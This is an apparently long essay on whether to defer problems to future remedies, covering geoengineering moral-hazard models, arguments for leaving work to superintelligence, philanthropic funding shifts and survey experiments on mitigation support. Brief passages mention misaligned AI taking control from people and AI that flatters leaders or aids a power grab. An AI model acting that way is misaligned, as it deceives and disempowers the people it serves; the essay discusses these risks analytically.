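Waiting delays the start of a calculation but shortens the calculation itself. A calculation that takes less than 26 months on today's computers should start at once, because waiting would add more time than a faster machine would save. For a longer one, the astronomers should wait until a new computer could do it in 26 months. If a calculation would take 41.2 months today, they should start it after a year, and they would then finish 3.25 months earlier than if they had begun immediately.

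The argument works because waiting does no harm and does not make the astronomers' calculation any longer. If the calculation grew by 1.5% for every month of delay, the astronomers should start the 41.2-month job at once. The climate problem does grow in this way, because each year of delay in cutting emissions adds to the carbon dioxide that a later technology would have to remove.

Waiting also makes sense only if it doesn't slow progress. A few astronomers can postpone buying a computer without slowing the industry, but if every customer did the same, manufacturers would have no money to develop faster machines. Solar panels became cheap partly because people bought them while they were expensive. If everyone had waited for the price to fall, they might still be expensive.

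Kennedy's calculation also assumes steady growth, not a sudden discovery. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, Kennedy concluded that travellers should not delay in the hope of a breakthrough that beats the known growth rate. Most hopes that AI will solve climate change depend on such a breakthrough. The calculation therefore supports postponing an AI-driven drug search until next year's better model, provided nobody needs the drug sooner, but gives much less support for postponing emission cuts.

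### Leaving the remedy to a later generation

The discussion so far has assumed that the same government decides both today and later. In climate policy, the people who cut emissions and those who use a later remedy may live decades apart and want different things. The present generation might cut emissions less because it expects its successors to use the remedy. It might also worry that they will use it too freely.

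Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, modelled both concerns for solar geoengineering. Events happen in four steps:

1. The present generation decides whether to pay for research that will make geoengineering possible.
2. It chooses what share of its emissions to cut.
3. The climate turns out to be either mild or highly sensitive to carbon.
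4. The next generation decides how much geoengineering to use.

Cutting a share A of emissions costs A², so each further cut is more expensive than the last. In a mild climate, the damage from warming is the square of the carbon left over. In one of the paper's examples, the climate has a 10% chance of being sensitive, in which case the damage is four times as high. Geoengineering can offset any amount of the remaining carbon, but each unit does 1.15 of damage through side effects such as changed rainfall.

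The next generation uses geoengineering as long as another unit prevents more damage from warming than it causes in side effects. If the present generation has cut about half its emissions, the next will use a good deal of geoengineering if the climate is sensitive and none if it is mild. Because the present generation foresees this, its best cut is 50.4%, compared with 56.5% if geoengineering were unavailable.

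Goeschl and colleagues argue that this reduction is justified substitution, not moral hazard. The present generation has considered the harm to its successors, and it cuts emissions less because those successors will have another way to deal with a bad outcome. *Solar geoengineering, uncertainty, and the price of carbon*, which uses a fuller model of the climate and the economy, also finds a moderate effect, with emission cuts falling by up to eight percentage points and the carbon price by up to 15%.

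Now suppose the next generation will be biased in favour of geoengineering and will ignore part of the side effects. It might panic in a climate emergency, for example, or an industry that had grown up around the technology might lobby for its use. One might expect the present generation to give up on emission cuts, since its successors will dim the sun anyway. The model predicts the opposite:

- If the next generation ignores up to about 14% of the side effects, nothing changes, because it still leaves geoengineering alone in a mild climate.
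- Between 14% and 26%, the present generation cuts more, so that too little carbon remains for its successors to want geoengineering in a mild climate.
- Above 26%, the next generation uses geoengineering in either climate, and every tonne cut today reduces how much it uses. The best cut is 57.5%, slightly more than if geoengineering did not exist.
- Above about 41%, the present generation does better not to develop the technology at all, even if the research is free. It then cuts 56.5%.

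This result depends on how much the present generation cares about harm to the next. The example gives that harm the same weight as costs today. If the present generation gave it half as much weight, its best cut would be 39% without geoengineering and 29% with it, and a bias among its successors would no longer raise the cut. People who care less about the future reduce their efforts by a larger proportion when a remedy becomes available, and have less interest in preventing its overuse.

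The technology in this model always works as expected once someone has paid for the research. Quaas, Quaas and colleagues (2017), in *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?*, instead model research that may show either that geoengineering is safe or that it does more harm than good. The present generation decides whether to do the research, its children decide how far to cut emissions, and its grandchildren live with the climate and decide whether to use geoengineering. All three generations would make the same decision about using it in the same situation.

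Research on geoengineering makes its use more likely, and under some conditions it lowers the average emission cut. Quaas and colleagues show that neither effect makes the research a mistake. If the research shows that geoengineering is safe, the next generation can cut emissions less. They will cut more if it turns out to be harmful, because they will know they have no easy alternative to cutting emissions.

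The present generation would rationally refuse to do the research only if two conditions held. First, its children would have to care less about the grandchildren than it wants them to. Suppose the present generation gives its children's welfare a weight of 0.5 and its grandchildren's a weight of 0.4, while each generation gives the next a weight of 0.5. The present generation would then want its children to spend a dollar whenever this saved the grandchildren at least $1.25, but the children would spend it only to save them at least $2. Second, the children would have to respond so weakly to bad news about geoengineering that their extra emissions cuts after bad news did not make up for their smaller cuts after good news.

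The same test applies to research on AI as a remedy. A study that might find AI unable to deliver cheap carbon removal is useful in a way that a promotional estimate of AI's benefits is not, because that finding could prompt people to cut emissions more.

### Promises that a later government will not keep

A remedy can also weaken present effort when every government cares about the future, because companies decide what to build based on the taxes they expect. In *Mirage on the horizon*, Acemoglu and Rafey (2023) study a government that always sets the carbon tax that is best at the time but cannot commit to a future tax. A breakthrough in geoengineering makes each tonne of carbon less harmful, so the government lowers the tax. Energy companies foresee this and have less reason to switch to clean technology. Under some conditions, the breakthrough leaves both the environment and society worse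 off.

Good news can do harm. For example, a power company might have a choice between building a clean plant for 30 and continuing to burn coal, which does damage worth 50. The clean plant would also give other companies free experience worth 20. If the company expects a carbon tax equal to the damage, it builds the plant to avoid paying 50, and society's net cost is 10, which is the 30 spent on the plant minus the 20 that other companies gain.

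A breakthrough then halves the damage from coal to 25, and the tax falls with it. Paying the tax is now cheaper than building the plant, so the company keeps burning coal. Society bears 25 in damage, compared with a net cost of 10 before the breakthrough. The government would like to promise a tax of 35 so that the company builds the plant. But if the company hasn't built it by the time the tax is due, a tax of 35 would only discourage producing electricity that is worth more than the harm it does. The company knows that the government would then lower the tax to 25.

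Expecting a breakthrough can stop the company from building the clean plant even if the breakthrough never happens. If the company thinks the breakthrough has a 90% chance of happening, it expects an average tax of 27.5 and does not build. If the breakthrough then fails, coal will do its full damage of 50 and there will be no clean plant. In this example, the expectation stops the company from building only when the chance is above 80%, so a vague hope would not be enough to stop it.

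This result depends on the assumptions that the government cannot make a credible promise about the tax and that the company receives too little of the benefit from building the plant. A subsidy paid when the company builds would solve both problems, because it doesn't depend on what a later government does. In the example, any subsidy above 5 makes the clean plant worth building even after the breakthrough.

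Forecasts about AI could discourage clean investment in the same way if investors expected AI to reduce the harm from emissions and expected governments to lower carbon taxes in response. If investors instead expected AI to make clean energy cheaper, they might still postpone their plants, but because of the prospect of a better product rather than a lower tax.

### Remedies that lead countries to cut more

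The prospect of a remedy can also lead a country to cut emissions more, if another country's use of that remedy would harm it. Suppose a low-lying country is ready to protect itself with solar geoengineering, which would change rainfall and do 30 units of damage to a large neighbour. The neighbour could prevent this by spending 20 units on emission cuts deep enough to make geoengineering unnecessary. The cuts would bring it only 12 units of other benefits, so it would not make them without the threat of geoengineering. With the threat, the cuts are worth 42 units to the neighbour, so it makes them.

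*The Tuvalu Syndrome* (Adam Millard-Ball, 2012) shows that a credible threat of geoengineering by one country can strengthen emission cuts and support a treaty that every country joins. Juan Moreno-Cruz found that when countries differ in how much geoengineering would harm them, the threat can lead them to cut emissions more than would be best for the world as a whole. When countries are alike, the prospect of geoengineering can instead weaken their cuts.

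These models apply only when somebody fears a remedy and some country would use it. The hope that AI will invent a cheap and harmless way to remove carbon dioxide meets neither condition, because no country would cut its emissions to stop another from using it. If AI instead made solar geoengineering cheap enough for one country to use alone, the threat of its use would become more credible, and countries that expected to suffer from the side effects would have more reason to cut their emissions.

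## Which problems can be left to superintelligence

The climate models weigh one remedy against one problem. Some people who expect superintelligence make a much broader claim, that nearly everything except alignment can wait for it. Their argument has three steps:

1. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will kill people or take control from them for good, and whatever they had achieved on other problems will no longer matter.
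2. If superintelligence is aligned, it will solve those other problems faster and better than people can today.
3. Either way, present effort on anything except alignment makes little lasting difference, so people should work on alignment and leave the rest.

The argument is common in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They already compare causes as different as malaria and nuclear war, so a technology that might solve all of them would affect every comparison.

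In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this picture of the future "all or nothing" and argue against it. They too see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, but they conclude that only some problems can wait.

### How much value other work loses

The argument leaves out outcomes in which AI neither kills everyone nor solves the problem. Consider a campaign against factory farming that would produce results in 2045. Suppose there is a 20% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone first, a 50% chance that aligned AI ends factory farming without the campaign's help, and a 30% chance that neither happens. The campaign then keeps 30% of the expected value it would have had without AI. That is a large loss, but the campaign is far from useless. Anyone who calls it useless has to argue that the third outcome is almost impossible.

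The risk of an AI catastrophe alone rarely removes most of the value of working on other problems. A nuclear war could also make most other work pointless, yet few people conclude that everyone should drop what they are doing to prevent one. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, work on malaria or animal welfare still matters in the other 90% of cases. Some catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, would leave people alive, and work on democratic institutions could help prevent those.

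Whether AI will solve these problems depends on who controls it, since even an aligned system will end malaria only if its developers or users want it to. If the system follows the preferences that most people now reveal when they shop, it might make factory farming cheaper and larger.

A more moderate version of the argument survives these objections. Someone could say that the prospect of AI removes 50% to 90% of the value of other work, as in the example of the campaign, and that a donor should respond to a loss of that size. Whether the donor should move the money depends on what else it could do. Suppose a health grant would do 100 units of good without AI, and the prospect of AI halves that to 50:

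- If an AI safety grant does 150 units, the donor should have preferred it anyway. AI safety outweighs health here, and the hope that AI will cure diseases makes no difference to the choice.
- If the AI safety grant does 60 units, the donor should switch, and the hope of cures is the reason.
- If the AI safety grant does 5 units, the donor should stay with health, even if the prospect of AI removes 90% of the health grant's value.

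Many people who favour AI safety rely on the comparison in the first case. They think other work is about as useful as it ever was, but that AI matters more. Showing that AI will not solve malaria does not answer their argument. Some donors, however, doubt that their money can influence AI at all. For them, a health grant may still be the best choice even if it has lost most of its value.

AI can also make work on other problems more valuable. Limits on the sale of ingredients for biological weapons do little good while most would-be attackers don't know how to make a weapon. If AI supplies that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and controlling their sale is much more useful. So causes outside AI can't all be discounted by the same amount.

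### Work that AI would overtake

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, paying people to search for candidate drugs by hand has limited benefit, because their results matter only until the AI arrives and produces far more. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late in a period of very rapid progress. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

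The drug example applies to only part of drug development. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. A health agency that shares their view has a reason to cut back its manual search for drug candidates, but not its capacity to test them in patients.

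Work that pays off quickly, such as building the stock of protective masks, keeps most of its value. An insecticide-treated bednet protects people from malaria for about three years. With the same formula and discount rate, a 5% yearly chance of a complete solution lowers the net's value by 7%, and a 17% chance lowers it by 21%. Someone who is certain that AI will end malaria in five years still has reason to prevent deaths before then.

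### Work that has to come first

Deferral fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example, a politician or the head of an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to seize complete control of a country. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized control would also control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than an AI takeover, since an AI-driven takeover is easier with help from powerful humans. AI might also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before anyone can use AI to manage the problem well.

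Sometimes the problem can be delayed instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time. People could then use superintelligence to work out how to govern space before the first settlers claim it. The delay would make deferral reasonable, but people would have to negotiate the agreement first.

In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem does. Governments are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. But a rule that lasted through 60 years of ordinary progress might not last through a century's worth of change in a decade,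 so the chance to set rules early is a weaker reason for early work than the risk of a power grab that nobody could reverse.

Delays in human institutions are a firmer reason. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and superintelligence might not make them much faster. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so whoever holds power when superintelligence arrives will probably have gained it beforehand, and will rely largely on what they already know. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

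Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of being first to superintelligence, the winner could take everything, and each country values four times the resources only twice as much. Without a deal, each expects half the value of total victory. If they agree that the winner will leave the loser 20% of the resources, each expects 67%, so both should sign. Once one country has won, sharing would reduce the value of its victory by about 11%, so it would have no reason to offer.

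The winner would also have a reason to break the deal, just as the government in Acemoglu and Rafey's model cannot commit to a future carbon tax. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could make such promises binding, for example by building a treaty into both countries' automated armies in a way each can verify. That would help only if the technology arrived before either country won.

Early work can also change the help that AI gives. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways:

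- People can bring the help forward by collecting specialist data or defining research questions now. During very rapid progress, gaining even a few months could be enormously useful. They can also remove the rules that keep American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs from easily using the best available models.
- Developers can decide what kind of advice AI gives. One system might flatter a president and help with any scheme, while another might challenge the president's beliefs and refuse to help with a power grab.
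- Governments can influence who has access. If only a few company leaders can consult a superintelligence, the public will find it harder to hold them to account.

A government that accepts these points can respond to the expectation that AI will solve a problem by changing the kind of work it does, without doing less. A health ministry might hire fewer chemists to screen compounds and spend the savings on patient data and faster trials.

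The same reasoning weakens the deferral argument's case for treating alignment as an exception. If superintelligence will do all research better, it will do alignment research better too, and some people who would leave other problems to AI also want to automate alignment. Defenders of the argument can reply that alignment must come first because nobody can rely on an AI's help until it is trustworthy. But preventing a coup must also come first, as must any treaty that countries will sign only before the race is over.

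### Problems that need more than an invention

AI is most likely to solve a problem if only a discovery is missing. Developing a better malaria drug comes close to this, because no industry has profits from malaria that it would use AI to protect. Somebody would still have to pay for the drug and deliver it. Effective HIV treatments already exist, for example, but many patients depend on clinics and supply chains that lost their funding when the United States cut foreign aid.

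The Gates Foundation, one of the largest private funders of global health, will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). But its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

Factory farming is harder to leave to AI because the outcome would still depend on what people do. An AI system might invent a way to grow meat cheaply without animals, but companies would have to build the factories, governments would have to permit the product, and consumers would have to want it. Many people have been slow to accept meat substitutes. Meat producers could also use AI to cut their own costs and lobby against the competition.

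These obstacles might be weaker than they look. AI could design efficient production methods from the start and attract so much investment that companies built enough plants within a few years. If the new meat were far cheaper, people might change their habits quickly, and richer consumers could pay for better treatment of the remaining animals. A superintelligence might also find political solutions that nobody has imagined. But someone who defers the problem in the hope of such a solution is relying on an unknown method, and should consider it less likely than a new drug.

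In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will, though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call a technology "normal" even if it can transform society.

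Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Optimists say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but they think most people stop there instead of asking whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it. They also call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence.

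MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster change than Kapoor and colleagues do. On the faster forecast, slow institutions are dangerous because technology will outrun them, so people should prepare institutions in advance. If change is as gradual as Kapoor and colleagues expect, slow institutions also delay the benefits of AI. Patients and farm animals would then wait longer for AI to help them, and ordinary measures to help them would keep more of their value. Both forecasts support reforming institutions now.

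### Waiting until the picture is clearer

People can also argue for waiting without expecting AI to solve anything. AI may change the economy, politics and technology so much that plans made today will soon be obsolete. On this view, a charity should save its money and decide what to do after the change.

The philosopher Toby Ord examined a version of this idea in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which considers when people should work on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He calls the main reason for delay "nearsightedness". Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn that another approach was better, that another risk was greater, or that ordinary researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thinks it plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

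Other work is more valuable when done early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner saves more effort. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come at the start. An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this last effect. He thinks it plausible that early work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

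In 2014, Ord advised building up people, money and influence first and doing most of the specific research later. At the time, the median answer in a survey of 174 experts gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and leading researchers put it at 2050. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If transformative AI could instead arrive within a few years, people can already see the problem more clearly, and they have less time to benefit from growth in those resources. Money that earns 3% a year after inflation doubles in about 23 years but grows by only 16% in five. On this shorter timeline, Ord's reasoning therefore favours much more direct work now.

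Waiting also has drawbacks for charities outside AI. If a malaria programme closes until the future is clearer, its staff will find other jobs, and there may be nobody left who knows how to use what AI invents. Some knowledge, such as which animals can suffer, will stay useful whatever happens. And if a charity has no idea whether AI will help or hinder its plan, the two possibilities roughly cancel out, so its best plan today is still the best one.

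### What people who expect transformative AI have done

A funder might take money away from nuclear or climate work because AI seems more urgent, or because AI seems likely to solve the problem. Only the second motive is deferral, and the two should lead to different behaviour. If its budget grew, a funder that had cut other work because AI was more urgent could restore it, while one relying on AI would see little reason to. A funder relying on AI should also drop projects whose benefits are twenty years away and keep those that help people next year.

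80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, made one of the clearest shifts toward AI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but also covered many others. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the charity would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The charity also raised its bar for listing other jobs and for new articles and podcasts on other topics.

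Its reasons were that AGI by 2030 is plausible, that people have a chance to influence it before laws and norms are fixed, and that the organisation had too few staff to cover AI well alongside everything else. It never claimed that AI would solve the problems it was leaving. It acknowledged that they would become more neglected and encouraged others to start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected AI to solve those problems.

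Coefficient Giving, a large funder that thinks transformative AI may come soon, has expanded several causes at once. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | AI safety and security | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

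Biosecurity grants have grown about fivefold in two years, nearly as fast as AI grants. In *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, the funder says AI could transform human health but warns that it could make biological weapons easier to develop. The prospect of powerful AI has therefore led this funder to spend more on reducing pandemic risk.

Coefficient Giving's spending on global health is rising too. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced new money for programmes chosen by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, including $2 billion for malaria. Coefficient Giving expects other donors to give much more in the coming years, and it is spending sooner, rather than holding back, so that those donors will have good projects to support. The malaria money doesn't rule out a belief in leaving some problems to AI, since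 a funder that expected AI to cure malaria in ten years should still buy bednets now. But the growth in spending across so many areas fits urgency better than deferral.

The evidence from smaller funders is less reassuring. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, allocated about $34.2 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the fund's 89 grantees by cause and estimates that $29.4 million, or 86%, went to AI. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, and all other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, received about $161,000. The classification is rough because some groups work in several areas, but even the highest estimate for those other risks is $292,000.

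The author's impression is that nuclear war and general disaster preparedness used to receive a larger share, but the analysis does not cover earlier years in the same detail. Many groups the fund had previously supported also moved into AI. Part of the change may therefore come from the groups' own decisions, and the allocations alone do not show the reasons for them.

*Historical EA funding data 2025 update* covers more of the movement's money. Its first version suggested that total giving had fallen since 2022 and that AI was crowding out global health. After readers supplied missing data, the author withdrew the claim of an overall decline, and the new figures showed GiveWell's funding holding steady. A quick breakdown of grants by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) showed that, compared with the previous five years or so, more money went to AI and about the same amount went to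 other catastrophic risks.

One reader found this hard to reconcile with the shrinking of organisations that work on those other risks. ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had laid off much of its staff, and two other research groups had also shrunk. Both accounts could be true, since the breakdown left out other funders, who may have cut back, and Open Philanthropy's steady total could have gone to different groups.

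At least one funder with a large AI programme is trying to reverse the decline in nuclear risk funding. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reports in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it helped launch a $10 million consortium in 2025 to revive nuclear philanthropy. That is small compared with AI funding, but more than 30 times the highest estimate of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave that year to all risks outside AI and biosecurity.

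None of these totals lists climate work separately, so they cannot show whether hope for an AI solution has reduced its funding. The best evidence of deferral is anecdotal. People who work on other causes have described potential funders who doubt the value of any project that won't produce results before AGI arrives or help prepare for it. Such funders would be withholding money because of what they expect AI to do, but nobody has measured how many there are or how much they have withheld.

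## What experiments on geoengineering found

For more than a decade, researchers have tested whether hearing about geoengineering makes people less willing to cut emissions. In a typical experiment, they randomly choose some participants to read about solar geoengineering or carbon removal, tell the others nothing about either, and compare how strongly the two groups support mitigation. Because the groups are random, the second group's answers can be used to estimate how the first would have answered without the information. That estimate covers only the participants, and usually only the few minutes that the experiment lasts.

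### Remedies that make the threat seem smaller

Some of the best-known evidence of deterrence concerns carbon removal. In 2017, Victoria Campbell-Arvai, Sol Hart, Kaitlin Raimi and Kim Wolske published an online survey experiment with 984 American adults. Some participants read about carbon removal in general, and others read about one method, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air or power plants that burn plant matter and store the gas. All the texts made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened gave less support to mitigation policies. Wolske told EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, that the need for carbon removal could have shown people how critical the problem was, but the team found the opposite.

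The fall in support was an indirect effect, which researchers calculate by multiplying the text's effect on perceived threat by the effect of perceived threat on support for mitigation. Suppose a text lowers perceived threat by 0.2 points, and each one-point drop in perceived threat lowers support by 0.5 points. The indirect effect is then a loss of 0.1 points. But the same text might also raise support directly, for instance by reminding people that the climate needs attention. If that adds 0.08 points, overall support falls by only 0.02 points. In the 2017 experiment, direct effects of this kind partly offset the indirect loss in some cases. The effect of perceived threat on support is also less certain than the effect of the text on perceived threat, because the researchers could randomly assign which text people read but not how threatened they felt.

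The pattern was stronger among conservatives than liberals, and it did not appear for every remedy. Reading about planting forests did not make climate change seem less threatening, and it directly raised conservatives' support for mitigation.

CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* describes two later experiments by the same four researchers. One put a message about carbon removal into a national survey. The other used four groups to separate the effect of that message from the effect of information about heat waves, floods and rising seas. The results were mixed, but hearing about carbon removal did not reduce support for climate policy. The 2017 finding is therefore better evidence of how deterrence could work than of how much deterrence to expect.

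The effect of solar geoengineering on support for mitigation can depend on how the technology is described. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) gave Americans different descriptions of it. A highly optimistic description, which suggested that people would not have to do much more about climate change, reduced support for mitigation, but a more moderate one did not. Support fell among both conservatives and non-conservatives. The study did not find that geoengineering made conservatives less sceptical that humans are changing the climate, although earlier research had suggested it might.

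People who believed the optimistic text and then wanted less mitigation reasoned sensibly from bad information. The experiment shows that an exaggerated promise can weaken present effort when people hear nothing to contradict it.

### Experiments in which support rose

Other researchers have found the clarion-call effect. In 2016, Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz reported an experiment in which about 650 people in Germany could spend their own money on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Those who had read about solar geoengineering were willing to pay more. Merk and Wagner call this experiment the first controlled study of geoengineering to measure what people did rather than what they said, and they link the result to fear of the technology.

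In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax. People given information about geoengineering were significantly more likely to support the tax. The increase came from people with egalitarian and communitarian values, who already tend to favour such policies.

Both results have the same statistical weakness. In their main analyses, the researchers adjusted for answers that people gave after reading the text, which may have changed those answers. For example, someone alarmed by reading about geoengineering may report the same level of worry as someone in the other group who has always been anxious about the climate. Treating the two as alike can bias the comparison in either direction.

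### Likes and newsletters on Facebook

Merk and Wagner's Facebook study consisted of three experiments and reached about 340,000 people. In each experiment, users saw one advertisement from a large American environmental group. The researchers recorded whether the users liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter.

The first experiment, in June 2018, reached about 172,000 users and produced 3,229 likes. Some advertisements asked whether clean technology could help with climate change and invited people to promote "rational" or "sensible" policy. Others asked the same about solar geoengineering. The two versions drew similar numbers of likes.

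A more aggressive pair of advertisements did produce a difference. Both attacked the oil industry for making excuses, but only one named solar geoengineering as its latest excuse. Among users interested in the environment, naming geoengineering raised the share of conservatives who liked the page by 0.61 percentage points and lowered the share of liberals by 0.74. This was mainly because the version that did not mention geoengineering appealed strongly to liberals and put conservatives off, so the result is not evidence that geoengineering itself made conservatives keener on climate policy.

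In 2019, Merk and Wagner tested longer messages on users interested in the environment. Some messages warned that a remedy must not distract from cutting emissions, while others presented it as a way to avoid cuts. About 91,000 people saw an invitation to sign up for the newsletter, and about 82,000 saw one to like the page. The table gives the share who responded.

| Message | Sign-ups, liberals | Sign-ups, moderates | Likes, liberals | Likes, moderates |
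|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts only | 2.06% | 1.34% | 2.70% | 2.55% |
| Solar geoengineering must not distract from cuts | 0.89% | 0.86% | 3.07% | 3.56% |
| Solar geoengineering instead of cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 2.74% | 2.40% |
| Carbon removal must not distract from cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 2.60% | 2.76% |
| Carbon removal instead of cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 2.13% | 2.22% |

The newsletter results appear to show strong deterrence. Every message that mentioned a remedy cut sign-ups among liberals by 36% to 57%, and moderates reacted similarly. Conservatives also signed up less often, but the differences were not statistically significant.

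The weaker responses to messages about remedies may not mean that people relaxed because they expected a rescue. Messages that presented a remedy as a replacement for emission cuts asked people to support work on that remedy, so a weak response to them does not show a loss of interest in cutting emissions. Liberals responded least to a message that warned against distraction and asked for help with emission cuts, which is hard to explain if they were relying on a rescue. The messages about remedies were also longer and covered an unfamiliar subject. When Merk and Wagner used the same messages to ask for likes, most of the losses disappeared, and moderates responded more often to the warning about solar geoengineering than to the message about emission cuts alone.

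Merk and Wagner conclude that there is no consistent effect in either direction. That fits the three experiments taken together. But the large losses came from the action that took more effort, and nobody has fully explained them.

### What an equivalence test adds

In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) suspected that earlier results disagreed partly because the studies used different methods. People who can tell that a study is about climate change may give the answers they think the researchers want. Any text about geoengineering also reminds people of climate change, and the reminder alone might affect them. People can also say they support a policy without giving anything up.

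They designed their experiment to avoid these problems. In March 2022, 2,284 Americans each read three short texts. Everyone read one on abortion and one on gene editing. The other explained solar geoengineering to 910 people, ordinary ways of cutting emissions to 678, and racism to 696. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to one of three charities, one of which worked on climate change. They could also open links to real petitions. They then rated, from 1 to 5, their support for a carbon tax and their intention to cut their own emissions, with a small bonus scheme to encourage honest answers.

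| Outcome | Text on racism | Text on cutting emissions | Text on geoengineering | Effect ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 5 points |
| Average gift to it | 3.16p | 3.32p | 3.40p | 1.3p |
| Opened the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 6 points |
| Support for a carbon tax | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 | 0.21 |
| Intention to cut emissions | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 0.20 |

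Compared with the text on racism, the text on geoengineering had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes. That alone would be little evidence that the text had no effect. In a study of forty people, for example, the result would be so uncertain that it would probably not be significant even if the text halved donations.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Take the share of people who gave to the climate charity, and suppose that only a change of 5 percentage points or more would matter. After adjusting for age, politics and other differences, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo estimated that the geoengineering text raised this share by 0.6 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.7 points. The test then has two parts:

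1. Assume that the text really lowers giving by 5 points. The estimate is 5.6 points above that, or 3.3 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 experiments.
2. Assume that the text really raises giving by 5 points. The estimate is 4.4 points below that, or 2.6 standard errors, which would happen about once in 200.

Both assumptions fit the data so badly that the researchers could reject them at a strict 1% standard, so the true effect almost certainly lies between −5 and +5 points. With a quarter as many participants, the standard error would have been twice as large, and the same estimate of 0.6 points would not have ruled out either assumption at that standard.

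The answer still depends on how large an effect must be to matter. Only about 15% of people gave to the climate charity, so a fall of 5 percentage points would mean losing a third of the donors. The estimate rules out a fall of more than about 3.4 points, but a fall of that size would still be nearly a quarter of donors. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tried three definitions of a negligible effect, and only the loosest was met for all five outcomes.

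Support for the carbon tax comes closest to showing deterrence. It was 0.08 points lower after people read the geoengineering text, and a difference that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the text had no effect. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

People who read about geoengineering intended to cut emissions about as much as people who read about racism, and less than people who read about cutting emissions. The second difference was statistically significant, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. They don't regard it as moral hazard, because geoengineering did not push intentions below those of people who read nothing about climate. But if a television programme with time for one climate story covers geoengineering instead of wind farms, its viewers may end up less willing to cut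 emissions than they would have been, even if the geoengineering story itself does no harm.

### Balanced information and faith in technology

In April 2024, researchers ran a survey experiment with 2,509 Americans in four groups. One group read about cutting emissions, one about spraying particles into the stratosphere, one about both, and one about neither. This factorial design shows the effect of each message alone and in combination. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards.

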